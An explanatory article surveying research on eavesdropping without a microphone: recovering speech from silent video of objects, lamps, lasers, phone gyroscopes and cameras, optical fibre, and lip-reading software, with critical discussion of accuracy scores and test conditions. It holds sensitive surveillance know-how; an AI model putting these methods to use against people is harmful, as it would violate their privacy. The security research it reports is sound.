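# Machine learning that recovers speech from distance, vibration and video

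## How can speech be recovered without a microphone beside the speaker?

Speech can be recovered without a microphone from the vibration of nearby objects, the movement of the speaker's lips, and small disturbances in sensors built for other purposes. Security researchers, who study this as a form of eavesdropping, have recovered speech from silent video of a crisp packet, the light of a hanging bulb, the motion sensors in a phone, and radar echoes. Researchers in a related area infer what someone types from the sound of the keys. Many recent methods depend on machine learning because the raw signal is often too poor for a listener to understand.

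*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), describes the sound that reaches an ear or microphone as a series of changes in air pressure. In vowels, and in consonants such as b, d and m, air from the lungs makes the vocal folds in the larynx vibrate. In p and f the folds don't vibrate, and the sound comes from air bursting out for p or hissing through a narrow gap for f. When someone says "Please bring the blue folder to the meeting on Monday," a lip reader can see the lips close for the p of "please", the b of "bring" and the m of "Monday", though the three sounds look much alike.

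The pressure wave from speech spreads through the room and pushes on whatever it meets. *AccEar* (2022), a paper on phone accelerometers, lists some of the objects in which researchers have detected the resulting movement: a glass of water and a bag of chips in high-speed footage, a light bulb, the mechanical parts of a hard disk, and the vibration motor of a phone. *Invisible Ears at Your Fingertips* (2025), a paper on computer mice, describes how a robot vacuum cleaner's laser rangefinder can pick up the tiny movements that speech causes in surfaces. Other traces of speech don't depend on sound moving an object. Radio waves bounce off the moving mouth itself, and a portable speaker playing a voice gives off a magnetic signal.

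### What counts as a side channel

Security researchers call these traces side channels, meaning unintended physical effects, such as vibration, that give away information. They disagree on what the term covers. *A Survey on Acoustic Side Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (Taheritajar, Harris and Rahaeimehr, 2023) applies it to any use of a process's side effects to learn about the process, which covers nearly everything, since every process consumes energy. The US standards body NIST defines the term around leaks from cryptographic hardware, which would exclude the crisp packet.

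Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Acoustic Side Channels*, tried to settle what counts as an acoustic side channel with a systematic review ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge"). They searched the main security conferences from 2000 to 2024, along with leading journals, and sorted nearly fifty key papers into nine categories. They blame the confusion over the term partly on definitions that conflict or give no practical test. They also think that researchers mix up side channels, which they define as accidental leaks through a medium not designed for communication, with covert channels, in which a compromised insider leaks information on purpose. A recent wave of attacks that involve sound but only resemble acoustic side channels has added to the confusion. In DolphinAttack, for example, ultrasound carries commands into a voice assistant, so information enters the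 device and none leaks out.

Whether speech recovery counts as an acoustic side-channel attack is disputed. Wang and colleagues accept that it exploits side channels but deny that the channels are acoustic, because they classify a channel by what physically reaches the sensor. Gyrophone, a Stanford project, recovered speech from a phone's gyroscope, the sensor that measures rotation. Wang and colleagues class it as a vibration channel, because follow-up work suggested that the gyroscope responded more to the table's vibration than to sound in the air. They class Lamphone, the light-bulb method, as optical, but count attacks on typing as acoustic because the eavesdropper records the sound of the keys. They are inconsistent about "Light Commands", which controls a voice assistant with a laser. They first deny that it is a side-channel attack, then call it one a page later.

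Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in another *SoK*, divide the field by whether a sensor responds to something outside its designed function. A gyroscope that reacts to sound meets this test. Their review leaves out radar eavesdropping and keystroke inference, because a radar that measures small movements and a microphone that records key clicks are both working as designed. A manufacturer can try to repair a sensor that responds to the wrong thing, but there is no fault to repair in a radar that someone points at another person's furniture to eavesdrop.

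### Pitch, consonants and sampling rate

How much of the sentence survives in a trace depends first on frequency, the number of vibrations per second, measured in hertz (Hz). The vocal folds set the pitch of a voice, which *Voice analytics in the wild* puts at 85 to 155 Hz for adult men and 165 to 255 Hz for adult women. A voice also contains multiples of that pitch, called harmonics. The shape of the mouth strengthens some harmonics and weakens others, which lets listeners tell vowels apart. Jurafsky and Martin analyse a recording of the word "had" in which the vowel repeats about 234 times a second and has strong peaks near 930, 1,860 and 3,020 Hz.

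Consonants reach even higher frequencies. The hiss of s and z peaks between 3,000 and 8,000 Hz, according to a review by Monson, Hunter and colleagues (2014), *The perceptual significance of high-frequency energy in the human voice*. Losing these frequencies makes words harder to tell apart. Stops such as p and t, hissing sounds such as f and s, and the nasals m and n together account for 80% of the consonant distinctions between English words, according to *Evaluation of a Frequency-Lowering Algorithm for Adults With High-Frequency Hearing Loss*, and the stops and hissing sounds have strong high-frequency parts.

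Listeners can understand speech without its highest frequencies. In early telephone research, they still scored about 95% on speech with nothing above 4,000 Hz, which is partly why telephones carry such a narrow band. However, *Sound frequency affects speech emotion perception* reports that removing everything above about 500 Hz preserves a sentence's intonation but makes its words unintelligible. An eavesdropper who recovered only those low frequencies might hear the voice fall in pitch but not make out what was said.

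Noise masks the high frequencies of speech first because speech has little power there. In a vibration measurement, noise is anything other than the speech, such as a trembling hand, a passing lorry or the sensor's electronic hiss. Monson and colleagues put the energy above 5,000 Hz at typically 20 to 40 decibels below that of the low frequencies, or between a hundredth and a ten-thousandth of the power.

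Sampling rate, the number of measurements a sensor takes each second, sets a separate limit. A sensor needs at least two measurements in each cycle of a vibration, one for each half of the swing, so the highest frequency it can represent faithfully is half its sampling rate, called the Nyquist frequency. By default, Android limits a phone's motion sensors (the gyroscope, and the accelerometer, which measures movement) to 200 measurements a second, so they can faithfully represent only frequencies below 100 Hz. Almost all of the example sentence lies above that limit. A woman's pitch is normally above it, a man's is mostly above it, and the hiss at the end of "please" is at thirty to eighty times the limit.

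Frequencies above the limit do not simply vanish. *Nyquist frequency*, a phonetics reference page, words the rule carefully: half the sampling rate is the highest frequency that the samples can represent *unambiguously*. A faster vibration turns up in the data as a slower one, an effect known as aliasing. Xiao and colleagues give the arithmetic. A vibration at frequency f, with sampling rate s, appears at

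|f − k × s|, where k is f ÷ s, rounded to the nearest whole number.

At 200 measurements a second, a voice at 210 Hz appears at 10 Hz. A voice at 190 Hz, harmonics at 390 and 410 Hz, and a real 10 Hz wobble of the table also appear at 10 Hz. The ten 100 Hz-wide bands of speech between 0 and 1,000 Hz all overlap between 0 and 100 Hz.

In *Your Camera Can Hear You*, Ji, Wang and Zhang (2026) played audiobook sentences through the loudspeakers of six phones and recovered words from gyroscope readings that the phones' camera software passes to apps. Mean word accuracy fell as the readings became less frequent, from 52.1% at 800 to 1,000 readings a second to 32.4% at 400 to 499 and 2.3% at 200.

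Once a radar samples fast enough to capture the useful part of speech, though, extra measurements cannot make up for a surface that barely moves. *Who Speaks What from Afar* (2025) describes a radar that takes about 10,000 vibration measurements a second, enough to capture most of the frequencies a telephone carries and some beyond them. *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar! An End-to-End Eavesdropping System* (2025) disputes the common assumption that higher sampling rates give better results. In its tests, vibrations below 4,000 Hz were enough, and the choice of vibrating material mattered a great deal.

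### What machine learning adds

Ji and colleagues' system recovered roughly half the words from 1,000 readings a second. This is surprising because, even at that rate, the undistorted part of the signal stops at 500 Hz, about where human listeners can no longer make out the words. The system succeeded partly because aliasing scrambles the higher harmonics without destroying them. They still change in step with the speech, in a pattern that depends on the sampling rate and that a model can learn. The rest of the explanation is what the model has learned about language.

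Machine learning has three uses in this field, and a single system may combine two or more. The simplest is noise removal, in which a network trains on pairs of clean and degraded speech until it can suppress the parts of a signal that do not belong to the voice. The speech patterns it has learned affect which parts it keeps, but it works on material that the sensor recorded.

Estimating missing frequencies goes further, because the network adds sound that the sensor never captured. The low and high frequencies of speech tend to vary together, so a model can predict plausible high frequencies from the low ones. The radar system in *We Can Hear You with mmWave Radar!* uses two networks for this. A generator cleans up the distorted vibration pattern and fills in the higher frequencies, while a discriminator pushes the result towards intelligible speech. The final recording mixes measured and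 estimated sound, with nothing in the audio to distinguish them.

The remaining job is turning the signal directly into text, with no audio in between. Ji and colleagues chose this route because many different sounds could have produced the same scrambled trace, which makes working backwards to a clean recording close to hopeless on a phone that they had never measured. Their network instead assigns a character or a blank to each short slice of the signal, then merges repeated characters and drops the blanks. (The blanks keep the two n's of "dinner" from merging into one.) A recogniser of this type usually needs a separate language model, a program that estimates how likely a string of words is. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the speech-recognition chapter of *Speech and Language Processing*, give the usual way to combine the two. For a signal X and a candidate sentence Y,

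score(Y) = log P(Y given X) + λ × log P(Y in the language),

plus an adjustment for length. The weight λ sets how far the language model can overrule the signal. If the trace fits "blue folder" and "blue holder" equally well, the language term decides.

Both the filling-in of frequencies and the jump to text rely on knowledge of what speech usually sounds like as well as on the measurement. Human listeners also use such knowledge. *Perceptual Restoration of Temporally Distorted Speech in L1 vs. L2* describes an experiment in which native and non-native listeners heard identically degraded speech. At one level of distortion, the native listeners wrote down 85% of the words correctly and the non-native listeners 32%. The paper attributes the gap to knowledge of the language. Similarly, when Ji and colleagues passed their raw transcripts to a large language model, which received only the text,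 mean word accuracy rose from 52.1% to 60.1%.

A language model helps most when the wording is predictable, but an eavesdropper may care most about a surname, a sum of money or a date, where many answers are equally plausible. Wrong guesses also read as smoothly as right ones, which makes the output harder to rely on.

### How researchers score the result

The usual measure is the word error rate. It compares the transcript with what the speaker actually said and counts the fewest changes that would turn one into the other:

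word error rate = 100 × (substituted + missing + inserted words) ÷ number of words spoken.

Suppose a system transcribes the ten-word example as "Please bring a blue holder to meeting on next Monday." It has substituted two words ("a" for "the", "holder" for "folder"), missed one ("the") and inserted one ("next"). Four errors in ten words give an error rate of 40%. The rate can exceed 100%, because a system can insert any number of words that nobody spoke. If someone says "Yes, Monday" and the transcript contains five wrong words, two count as substitutions and three as insertions, which gives a rate of 250%.

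Higher word accuracy is better, unlike word error rate, but papers define it differently. Ji and colleagues subtract the word error rate from 100% and count anything below zero as zero, so their 52.1% accuracy corresponds to an error rate of about 48%. Jurafsky and Martin give error rates of about 1.4% for ordinary recognisers on good recordings from the same audiobook collection, and about 25% for dinner parties recorded with distant microphones. The same output from Ji and colleagues scores 74.3% when accuracy is measured by characters instead of words. Word error rate also counts every word equally. The transcript above with a 40% error rate still reveals that a meeting is on a Monday, while a transcript whose only error is "Sunday" for "Monday" has a 10% error rate but gives an eavesdropper the wrong day.

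An accuracy score is hard to interpret without knowing the vocabulary used in the test. In a closed-vocabulary test the system picks from a short fixed list, such as the ten digits, where random guessing would be right one time in ten. In an open-vocabulary test any word may occur, and Jurafsky and Martin put the vocabulary of open-ended tasks at 60,000 words or more. Digits are easy to recognise. In 1952 a Bell Labs machine recognised them from a single speaker with 97% to 99% accuracy by comparing each with ten stored patterns. Because digits are so easy, published attacks could work even with phone sensors limited to about 200 measurements a second. The rough rise and fall of energy across a whole word is enough to tell "seven" from "two", but far from enough to transcribe a conversation.

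It also matters whether the voice comes from a person's mouth (live speech) or from a device playing a call or recording (loudspeaker speech). When a phone plays the example sentence aloud, its loudspeaker shakes the casing that holds the gyroscope. Much less of the sound reaches the phone if someone across the table speaks the sentence, because it has to travel through the air or the tabletop. Ji and colleagues tested only loudspeaker speech, at full volume, so the person at risk in their scenario is typically the one at the other end of the call. Live speech does reach motion sensors in earphones strongly, because the wearer's voice travels through the bones of the head. *A Survey of Earable Technology* (2025) describes one system that recognises the wearer's words from up to 2,000 measurements a second, and another that still infers speech from 200.

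## Can a camera or a laser recover sound from a vibrating object?

Both a camera and a laser can recover sound from a vibrating object, and laser listening is decades older than machine learning. But in most published successes, a loudspeaker played speech loudly, close to the object or on the same table. Researchers have rarely tested a person talking at ordinary volume. *Laser Meager Listener* (Walker and Saxena, 2022) did so with a laser, and listeners made out almost none of the words.

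### Listening with a laser

When sound moves a window or a cup, light reflected from the surface carries a trace of the movement. Davis, Rubinstein and colleagues (2014), in *The Visual Microphone*, describe two instruments that use this. A basic laser microphone tracks the phase of the returning light, which is the point the light wave has reached in its cycle. The phase changes as the surface moves closer or further away. A laser vibrometer measures the Doppler effect, the change in a wave's frequency when it bounces off something moving. If the surface moves at speed v along the beam, and the light has wavelength λ,

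change in frequency = 2v ÷ λ.

A vibrometer measures a surface's speed, which rises and falls with the sound, so a computer can save the measurements as an audio file without a trained model. It can take about 44,000 measurements a second, which avoids the low sampling rates that limit a phone's motion sensors. Its limitation is that most objects move very little.

Walker and Saxena trace the idea to 1940, twenty years before the first laser. There is little public evidence of its use. Citing a single 2013 newspaper article, they write that the US "may have" used laser listening against Russian embassies, and that the CIA is believed to have used it to learn that Osama bin Laden was hiding in Abbottabad. FCDO Services' *Listening with lasers*, a British government page of security advice, describes the technique as expensive, very technical and typically used by hostile states. One manufacturer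 advertises a device that can reportedly pick up speech from a window 500 metres away. Walker and Saxena did not test it, because only police and government agencies can buy it.

Some researchers have aimed the laser at the speaker instead of at an object. Laser Focus World's *LASER-SPECKLE IMAGING* (2010) reports an experiment that reconstructed the live speech of a person 100 metres away. It tracked the movement of speckle, the grainy pattern that laser light makes on a rough surface, on the person's face. But the voice moves a speaker's face directly, whereas an object such as a cup moves only as much as the air or the table makes it. Walker and Saxena also think a real target would be hard to keep in the beam.

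Their own test began with the 2013 article, in which an intelligence expert described aiming a laser at a plastic cup in an office. They used two commercial vibrometers, which cost about $28,000 and $47,000 with software, to measure plastic, paper and foam cups of water and a double-glazed window. To make eavesdropping easier, they placed the laser 3 metres away, aimed it squarely at the object, and used a quiet room with a single voice half a metre from the cup. After software had cleaned up the recordings, 97 people wrote down the words they could make out.

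| Source of the voice | Object | Average listener | Best listener |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live speaker, 40–60 dB | Foam cup | 0.6% | 4.9% |
| Loudspeaker, through the air, 40–60 dB | Foam cup | 1.6% | 7.4% |
| Loudspeaker on the same table, above 70 dB | Foam cup | 17.8% | 65.4% |
| Loudspeaker on the same table, above 70 dB | Plastic cup | 7.6% | 38.3% |
| Loudspeaker on the same table, above 70 dB | Paper cup | 0.03% | 1.3% |
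| Loudspeaker, through the air, above 70 dB | Window | 0.1% | 3.7% |

Each percentage is the share of words in the recording that were transcribed correctly, with no penalty for inserted words. Where both vibrometers measured a setting, the table gives the one that scored higher. With a live speaker, nobody recovered any words from the plastic or paper cup.

The loudspeaker on the table represents a conference phone, whose vibrations travel through the tabletop into the cup. Windows are the traditional target, but even with loud speech directed at the glass, the best listener recovered fewer than one word in 25.

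Listeners seemed to do much better at telling whether the speaker was a man or a woman, scoring above 80% in many settings. These scores are weak evidence because the survey used only one recording from each setting. If a noisy recording of a man happens to sound male, nearly everyone gets it right. In other settings the score fell to 0% or 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

Machine learning added little here. Given the same cleaned-up recordings, Google's speech recogniser recognised at most 17% of the words. But the recogniser was a general-purpose service, and Walker and Saxena did not train a model on vibration data, so their test does not show how well such a model could do. The choice of cups may also have lowered the scores. When Davis and colleagues measured how far ten household objects moved when a loud tone played, a foam cup came eighth, well behind a crisp packet.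 Walker and Saxena limit their conclusion to commercial equipment and accept that an intelligence agency might do better.

A cheap laser can also pick up sound if the vibration is strong enough. In LidarPhone, Sami, Dai and colleagues (2020) used the laser rangefinder of a robot vacuum cleaner to recover speech played by a computer's loudspeaker from the vibrations of nearby objects. Walker and Saxena counter that the loudspeaker and the object shared a surface, which was also the most favourable setting in their own work.

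### Sound from silent video

A laser vibrometer works only if its beam reaches the object and reflects back. Davis and colleagues found that theirs worked much worse on a crisp packet without reflective tape. Their visual microphone needs only high-speed video of the object under ordinary light.

The movements in such a film are too small to see, typically between a hundredth and a thousandth of the width of a pixel. When the edge of a printed letter shifts by a thousandth of a pixel, the pixels along it become very slightly lighter or darker. Camera noise hides this change in any one pixel, but thousands of pixels change in step, so averaging them reveals the movement.

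The software first splits each frame into layers, each holding detail of one size and one direction, such as fine vertical lines. Detail in a layer looks like a patch of small waves. If the object moves, the phase of these waves changes almost in proportion to the distance moved. For each layer, the software adds up the changes across the picture:

movement at time t = sum over all pixels of A² × (phase at time t − phase in the first frame).

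A is the strength of the pattern at that pixel, so the lettering on a crisp packet counts heavily and the blank areas hardly count at all. The software then shifts the layers slightly in time so that their movements reinforce one another, and adds them together to get one number for each frame. It filters these numbers to remove noise, and they can then be played in order as a sound recording.

The camera's frame rate is the sampling rate of the recovered sound. Most of the speech tests used 2,200 frames a second, which captures frequencies up to 1,100 Hz, well below the hiss of an "s". Filming at 20,000 frames a second recovered some higher frequencies but made the images noisier, because each frame had less time to collect light.

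Davis and colleagues tried the method on a potted plant, a mug of water, a box of tissues, a foil container and several kinds of packet. Light objects worked best. A brick, included to check that the camera itself was not shaking, gave almost no signal, and a teapot moved dozens of times less than a crisp packet. In most experiments the camera was between half a metre and 2 metres away, under photographic lamps, while a loudspeaker played sound at 80 to 110 decibels. The paper compares 80 decibels to an actor's stage voice and 110 decibels to a jet engine 100 metres away.

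The scored speech test used two sentences, each played to a crisp packet in the voices of three different speakers. The sound recovered from video scored 0.59 to 0.77 on a standard intelligibility scale from 0 to 1. A laser vibrometer that measured the same packet at the same rate scored 0.68 to 0.76, so the camera came close to the laser. The scale measures how closely the recovered sound resembles the clean original, so a score of 0.7 does not mean that a listener would get 70% of the words. The paper gives no word error rate.

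The sound in this test was very loud. *Lamphone* (Nassi, Pirutin and colleagues, 2022), which later repeated the test with a lamp, reports that the speech averaged 95 decibels and the packet was 5 centimetres from the loudspeaker. Davis and colleagues found that an object's movement is roughly proportional to the sound's pressure. Since a drop of 20 decibels means a tenth of the pressure, speech at 60 decibels would move the packet about a fiftieth as far as speech at 95.

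Davis and colleagues also tried live speech. In one test, a man recited "Mary had a little lamb" beside a crisp packet. In another, the camera filmed a packet through soundproof glass from 3 to 4 metres away, in daylight, while someone nearby spoke the same rhyme and a short greeting. The researchers describe the second recording as noisy but comprehensible. The tests show that a live voice can move a packet enough for a camera to detect. They are much weaker evidence that a stranger could follow an unknown conversation, because the researchers did not score the recovered speech and almost any English speaker already knows the rhyme.

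Distance and lighting limit the method in a way that the paper puts into a simple relation:

signal-to-noise ratio ∝ D × √n ÷ σ,

where D is the movement in pixels, n the number of pixels that cover the object, and σ the noise in the picture. If the camera moves twice as far away without changing its lens, D halves and n falls to a quarter, so the ratio drops to a quarter of what it was. Poor light raises σ. The relation also assumes that sound causes most of the movement. In the laboratory a heavy plate held the object still, while in an ordinary room a draught or someone's footsteps could move it much further than a voice does.

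Sound can also be recovered without high-speed video. Most phones and many ordinary cameras have a rolling shutter, which records each frame row by row, so each row shows the object at a slightly later moment. A camera filming 60 frames a second can therefore yield tens of thousands of measurements a second. Davis and colleagues tested this by filming a sweet packet near a loudspeaker playing a reading of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". About 30% of the measurements were missing because the camera paused between frames. They recovered part of the sound, up to a limit of about 2,000 Hz set by the exposure time. They published the audio but no intelligibility score, and they did not test a live voice.

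All of this used conventional software rather than machine learning, and each video took two to three hours to process. Even when the software could not recover the words, it could often measure the pitch of a voice well enough to suggest whether a man or a woman was speaking.

### The light from a lamp

The visual microphone takes thousands of pictures a second and reduces each to a single number. Lamphone instead records the brightness of a light bulb through a telescope with a single light detector, in effect a one-pixel camera. Sound rocks the bulb, which slightly changes how much light reaches the detector.

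Nassi and colleagues first recovered sound from a hanging light bulb in 2020. The security writer Bruce Schneier reports in *Eavesdropping on Sound Using Variations in Light Bulbs* that their system worked from 25 metres away. It recovered a Beatles song well enough for the music-recognition app Shazam to identify it, and a recorded speech by Donald Trump well enough for Google's software to transcribe it. Google's recogniser was the only part of the transcription that used machine learning.

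In the 2022 paper, Nassi and colleagues switched to desk lamps and quieter sound. Tones at 60 and 70 decibels, played a few centimetres away, tilted a bulb by 0.002 to 0.035 degrees. To compare Lamphone with the visual microphone, they played the same six recordings at the same 95 decibels. Lamphone's average intelligibility was 0.69, against 0.68 for the visual microphone. (The paper's text gives Lamphone a lead of 0.1, but its figures show 0.01.) Two other measures favoured the visual microphone and one favoured Lamphone, so the two methods performed about equally well.

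The paper's more realistic test played sound at 75 decibels, which it takes as the typical volume of a virtual meeting. With the loudspeaker 25 centimetres from the lamp, intelligibility fell from 0.52 at 15 metres to 0.45 at 35 metres. With the loudspeaker 50 centimetres away, it fell from 0.46 to 0.36 over the same range. The paper's headline claim is "fair" intelligibility from 35 metres, but by its own interpretation of the scores, this holds only with the loudspeaker 25 centimetres from the lamp. At 50 centimetres, which the paper considers reasonable for someone at a desk, intelligibility is fair only up to 15 metres.

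Even those scores may overstate how well the method works. In a test from 10 metres, the strong part of the signal ended at about 400 Hz with the loudspeaker 25 centimetres from the lamp, and at about 340 Hz with it 50 centimetres away. Both are below the limit of about 500 Hz at which speech becomes unintelligible to listeners. The test also used only one sentence, Trump's "We will make America great again!", which many people could recognise from its rhythm alone.

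An eavesdropper needs a clear view of the bulb, which must be on. Other lights in the room made almost no difference, and an electric fan disturbed only frequencies below 120 Hz, which the software removed anyway. A fixed desk lamp gave a much weaker signal than adjustable ones. Nassi and colleagues recovered the speech with conventional filtering rather than a trained model, and every voice in their tests came from a loudspeaker.

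### When sound shakes the camera itself

A camera can pick up sound even when nothing useful is in the picture, because the camera itself can vibrate. A phone camera's lens hangs on tiny springs so that it can focus and correct for a shaky hand, and sound travelling through a table can move it. *Side Eye* (Long, Naghavi and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a steady tone. The picture shifted by about 8 pixels when the lens was free to move and by less than one when a magnet held it still. The rolling shutter turns this movement into slight distortions from row to row, which can be detected even in a video of the ceiling.

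The eavesdropper in this scenario is an app that has permission to use the camera but not the microphone. (Unlike Ji and colleagues' gyroscope attack, this one works from the picture itself.)

The recovered signals cover only a little over 600 Hz of the speech's frequency range, and people find them hard to understand. Long and colleagues therefore used machine learning to classify them, adapting HuBERT, a large network already trained on speech. They played 10,000 recordings of single digits, spoken by ten men and ten women, through a loudspeaker beside the phone. On the best of ten phones, the network correctly identified the digit 80.7% of the time, the speaker 91.3% and the speaker's gender 99.7%. On the worst phone, it identified 57.3% of digits.

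These are closed-vocabulary scores, and guessing would get 10% of the digits right. The researchers also split the recordings between training and testing at random, which helped the network because the same twenty voices appeared in both. This split fits their assumption that an eavesdropper already has samples of the target's speech, but it makes the scores weak evidence of how well the network would work on speakers it wasn't trained on.

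Accuracy depended heavily on loudness. With the camera facing a patterned carpet, the network recognised 79.7% of digits when the loudspeaker produced 85 decibels at a distance of one metre, 68.2% at 65 decibels and 27.7% at 55. At 65 decibels, accuracy fell to 32% when the camera faced a plain ceiling, which offers less texture to track. With the phone in a backpack and the loudspeaker on the floor at 85 decibels, accuracy was still 55.3%.

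Long and colleagues count an attack as successful if it does better than guessing, which is a low bar. The network recognised 14.3% of digits with the phone and loudspeaker on separate desks, and 15.2% with them in separate rooms. The researchers treat both results as slightly better than chance, but elsewhere in the paper they dismiss 16.0%, the score for very quiet speech, as within the range of random guessing. By that standard, they did not show that digits leak from one desk to another.

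In most tests on a phone model that had supplied no training data, the network still did better than guessing. On one Samsung phone, a network trained on a Google phone and an iPhone recognised digits better than one trained on the Samsung itself. An eavesdropper might therefore not need the same phone model as the victim. But Long and colleagues did not test a person speaking live.

### Speech through optical fibre

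The glass fibres that carry internet traffic also respond to vibration. Geophysicists already use them to detect earthquakes, with a technique called distributed acoustic sensing. An instrument at one end sends pulses of laser light down the fibre, and tiny imperfections in the glass scatter some of the light back. *Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) explains that vibrations stretch or squeeze the cable very slightly and leave an imprint on the returning light. If a stretch of fibre lengthens by ΔL, the phase of the light changes by

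2π × n × ΔL ÷ λ,

where λ is the wavelength and n describes how the glass slows the light, with a correction for the strain. The time that the light takes to return shows where along the cable the change occurred. The method also works on "dark" fibres, which telecom companies have installed but do not use.

Many homes and offices now have such fibres running along their walls, which raises the worry that someone at the other end could listen in. Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Hiding an Ear in Plain Sight*. They taped ordinary telecom fibre along the skirting board of a room and played sound at 80 decibels from a metre away, but recovered none of it. The same fibre clearly registered the steps of a leather shoe, because footsteps travel through the floor into the skirting board, while a voice in the air barely deforms the glass.

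To pick up speech, Zhang and colleagues had to add a structure to the fibre in the room that made it much more sensitive to sound in the air. In their scenario, the eavesdropper therefore needs access to both the victim's premises and the cabinet where different customers' fibres meet. They concede that someone with this access could spy in other ways, such as by intercepting internet traffic. They argue that fibre would appeal mainly where people search for hidden microphones, since it needs no electricity in the room and gives off no radio signal.

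With the added structure, Zhang and colleagues report capturing conversations while "retaining over 80% of the information" within 2 metres. According to their conference slides, the speech was 60 recorded clips from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, rather than live conversation, and they scored the results by word error rate. They used machine learning to recognise speech and household sounds such as coughing and typing. They also tried the system in an office, with more than 50 metres of fibre between two rooms. CyberInsider's *Standard fiber optic cables can be turned into remote microphones* reports that the system recovered intelligible speech there even with some noise, but that noise near the fibre could reduce accuracy considerably.

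Zhang and colleagues also defend the use of loud speech in this field. They measured human speech at 83.8 decibels on average and argue that the usual figures of 60 to 70 decibels come from measuring at a distance. Differences in measuring distance partly explain why papers disagree about what counts as normal volume. Walker and Saxena held their meter beside the cup and counted 40 to 60 decibels as normal conversation, while Long and colleagues measured a metre from the loudspeaker and used 65. Sound from a small source loses about 6 decibels each time the distance doubles, so a voice that measures 84 decibels at 10 centimetres from the mouth would measure about 64 at a metre. Eavesdropping depends on the sound level at the vibrating object, and a test at 80 or 95 decibels beside that object uses louder sound than most conversation would produce there.

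Other work on fibre uses event cameras, whose pixels report changes in brightness as they happen instead of recording whole frames. *Event-based Speckle Interrogation for High-Bandwidth Multi-point Optical Fiber Sensing* (2025) describes a system that reads vibrations at several points along a fibre from changes in a speckle pattern. To pick up airborne sound, the researchers laid the fibre over two plastic boxes with a phone loudspeaker in each. They recovered trumpet music and could largely tell the two boxes apart, but this demonstration did not include speech.

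A result from May 2026 is harder to reconcile with the failure of plain fibre in Zhang and colleagues' test. In *Privacy Concerns of DAS* (2026), Smith, Lythgoe and colleagues combined distributed acoustic sensing with neural-network transcription. According to a report in *Science* quoted in Slashdot's *Fiber Optic Cables Can Eavesdrop On Nearby Conversations*, the technique picked up the faint vibrations of nearby speech, and freely available software turned the data into "intelligible, real-time transcripts". On this account, the eavesdropper did not need to specially train the software. But "intelligible" is a judgement, and without an error rate the result is hard to compare with others.

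The way the fibre was laid may explain the difference. Awwad, Freire Hermelo and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Acoustic Sensing Over Deployed Telecommunication Fiber Networks*, stress that the signal depends on how firmly the fibre is connected to its cable, and the cable to its surroundings. A fibre resting on a panel that vibrates with the voice could pick up much more than one taped to a solid skirting board, so neither result necessarily holds for the cable in another building.

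## How well can software read lips?

Software reads lips well when a good camera films someone giving a talk, but badly when people are chatting. On LRS3, a test set of short clips from TED talks, a 2024 system got about one word in eight wrong from video alone. On recordings of Zoom conversations, three well-known systems each made nearly as many errors as there were words, or more.

Unlike recovering sound from vibrating objects, lip reading does not require a loud voice, because the mouth has to move to form words however quietly someone speaks. The software tracks the mouth's movement rather than the vibration of the sound, so ordinary video at 25 frames a second is enough. The visual microphone usually needed thousands of frames a second. Lip-reading tests are also more realistic in one respect, because they use video of people speaking instead of a loudspeaker.

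### Why different words look the same

Spoken English has about 40 distinct sounds, but a viewer can tell apart only 10 to 13 groups of them on the lips, according to *Diffusion Large Language Models for Visual Speech Recognition* (Yeo, Kim and colleagues, 2026). The sounds in each group, called a viseme, look alike because speakers make the differences between them out of sight, by vibrating the vocal folds, letting air out through the nose or raising the back of the tongue.

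Researchers group speech sounds differently. *The Lipreading Gap* (Jain and Harte, 2026) uses a finer scheme from Microsoft with 21 visemes. Even in that scheme, p, b and m share one group, and d, t and n share another, so the words "pat", "pad", "pan", "bat", "bad", "ban", "mat", "mad" and "man" all look the same.

In the sentence "Please bring the blue folder to the meeting on Monday," "meeting" looks just like "beating". A lip reader would choose "meeting" because people take folders to meetings. Context doesn't help with "Pat has signed" and "Matt has signed", which look identical and make equally good sense. Whole phrases can also be mistaken for each other. In *AI lip-reading tech cuts ambiguity and misinterpretation*, Uko (2026) warns that "olive juice" can pass for "I love you" across a noisy bar.

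The sounds within a group may still differ slightly in ways that software can detect. NVIDIA's *Algorithm Achieves Better Accuracy Than Humans at Reading Lips* (2016) reports that software from the University of East Anglia got better at telling p, b and m apart. Most later progress, though, has come from larger networks, more training data and better use of context.

### From video to words

Lip-reading software, which researchers call visual speech recognition, usually has two parts. The first is a video encoder. Other software finds the face and crops a small grey picture of the mouth from each frame, and the encoder turns the sequence of pictures into lists of numbers that describe how the mouth moves. It processes long stretches of video at once because a single frame of closed lips could belong to many different words.

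The second part, the decoder, turns those numbers into text. Early decoders worked much like Ji and colleagues' gyroscope system, which assigned a character or a blank to each slice of the signal. That method is fast, but it treats each piece of output as independent of the others, so it makes poor use of context. Most later decoders write the sentence from left to right, and each choice depends on the video and on the words already written:

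P(sentence given video) = P(word 1 given video) × P(word 2 given video and word 1) × P(word 3 given video and words 1 and 2) × …

Since 2024, several groups have used large language models as decoders, because these models can use likely wording to choose between "meeting" and "beating" when the encoder cannot tell them apart.

To train such a system, researchers need video of people talking, with transcripts of what they said. This labelled data is expensive to produce by hand. One alternative is to have an ordinary speech recogniser transcribe the soundtrack, then train the lip reader to produce the same words from the picture. Auto-AVSR, a 2023 system, reached 3,448 hours of training data this way.

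Another approach starts without transcripts. AV-HuBERT, an audio-visual relative of the network that Long and colleagues adapted for *Side Eye*, first learned how mouth movements and sounds go together by predicting hidden parts of the picture and sound in 1,759 hours of video. Its developers then needed only 433 hours of labelled video to train it to read lips. Both approaches use sound during training, but the finished systems can work from silent video.

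### Error rates on TED talks

Most lip-reading research reports results on LRS3. The table below lists the past results that Yeo and colleagues compiled, along with those of their own system.

| Year | Labelled video (hours) | Unlabelled video used first (hours) | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1,519 | – | 58.9% |
| 2019 | 31,000 | – | 33.6% |
| 2022 | 2,676 | – | 30.7% |
| 2022 (AV-HuBERT) | 433 | 1,759 | 28.6% |
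| 2022 | 90,000 | – | 17.0% |
| 2023 (Auto-AVSR) | 3,448 | – | 19.1% |
| 2024 | 100,000 | – | 12.8% |
| 2026 (Yeo and colleagues) | 433 | 3,305 | 19.4% |

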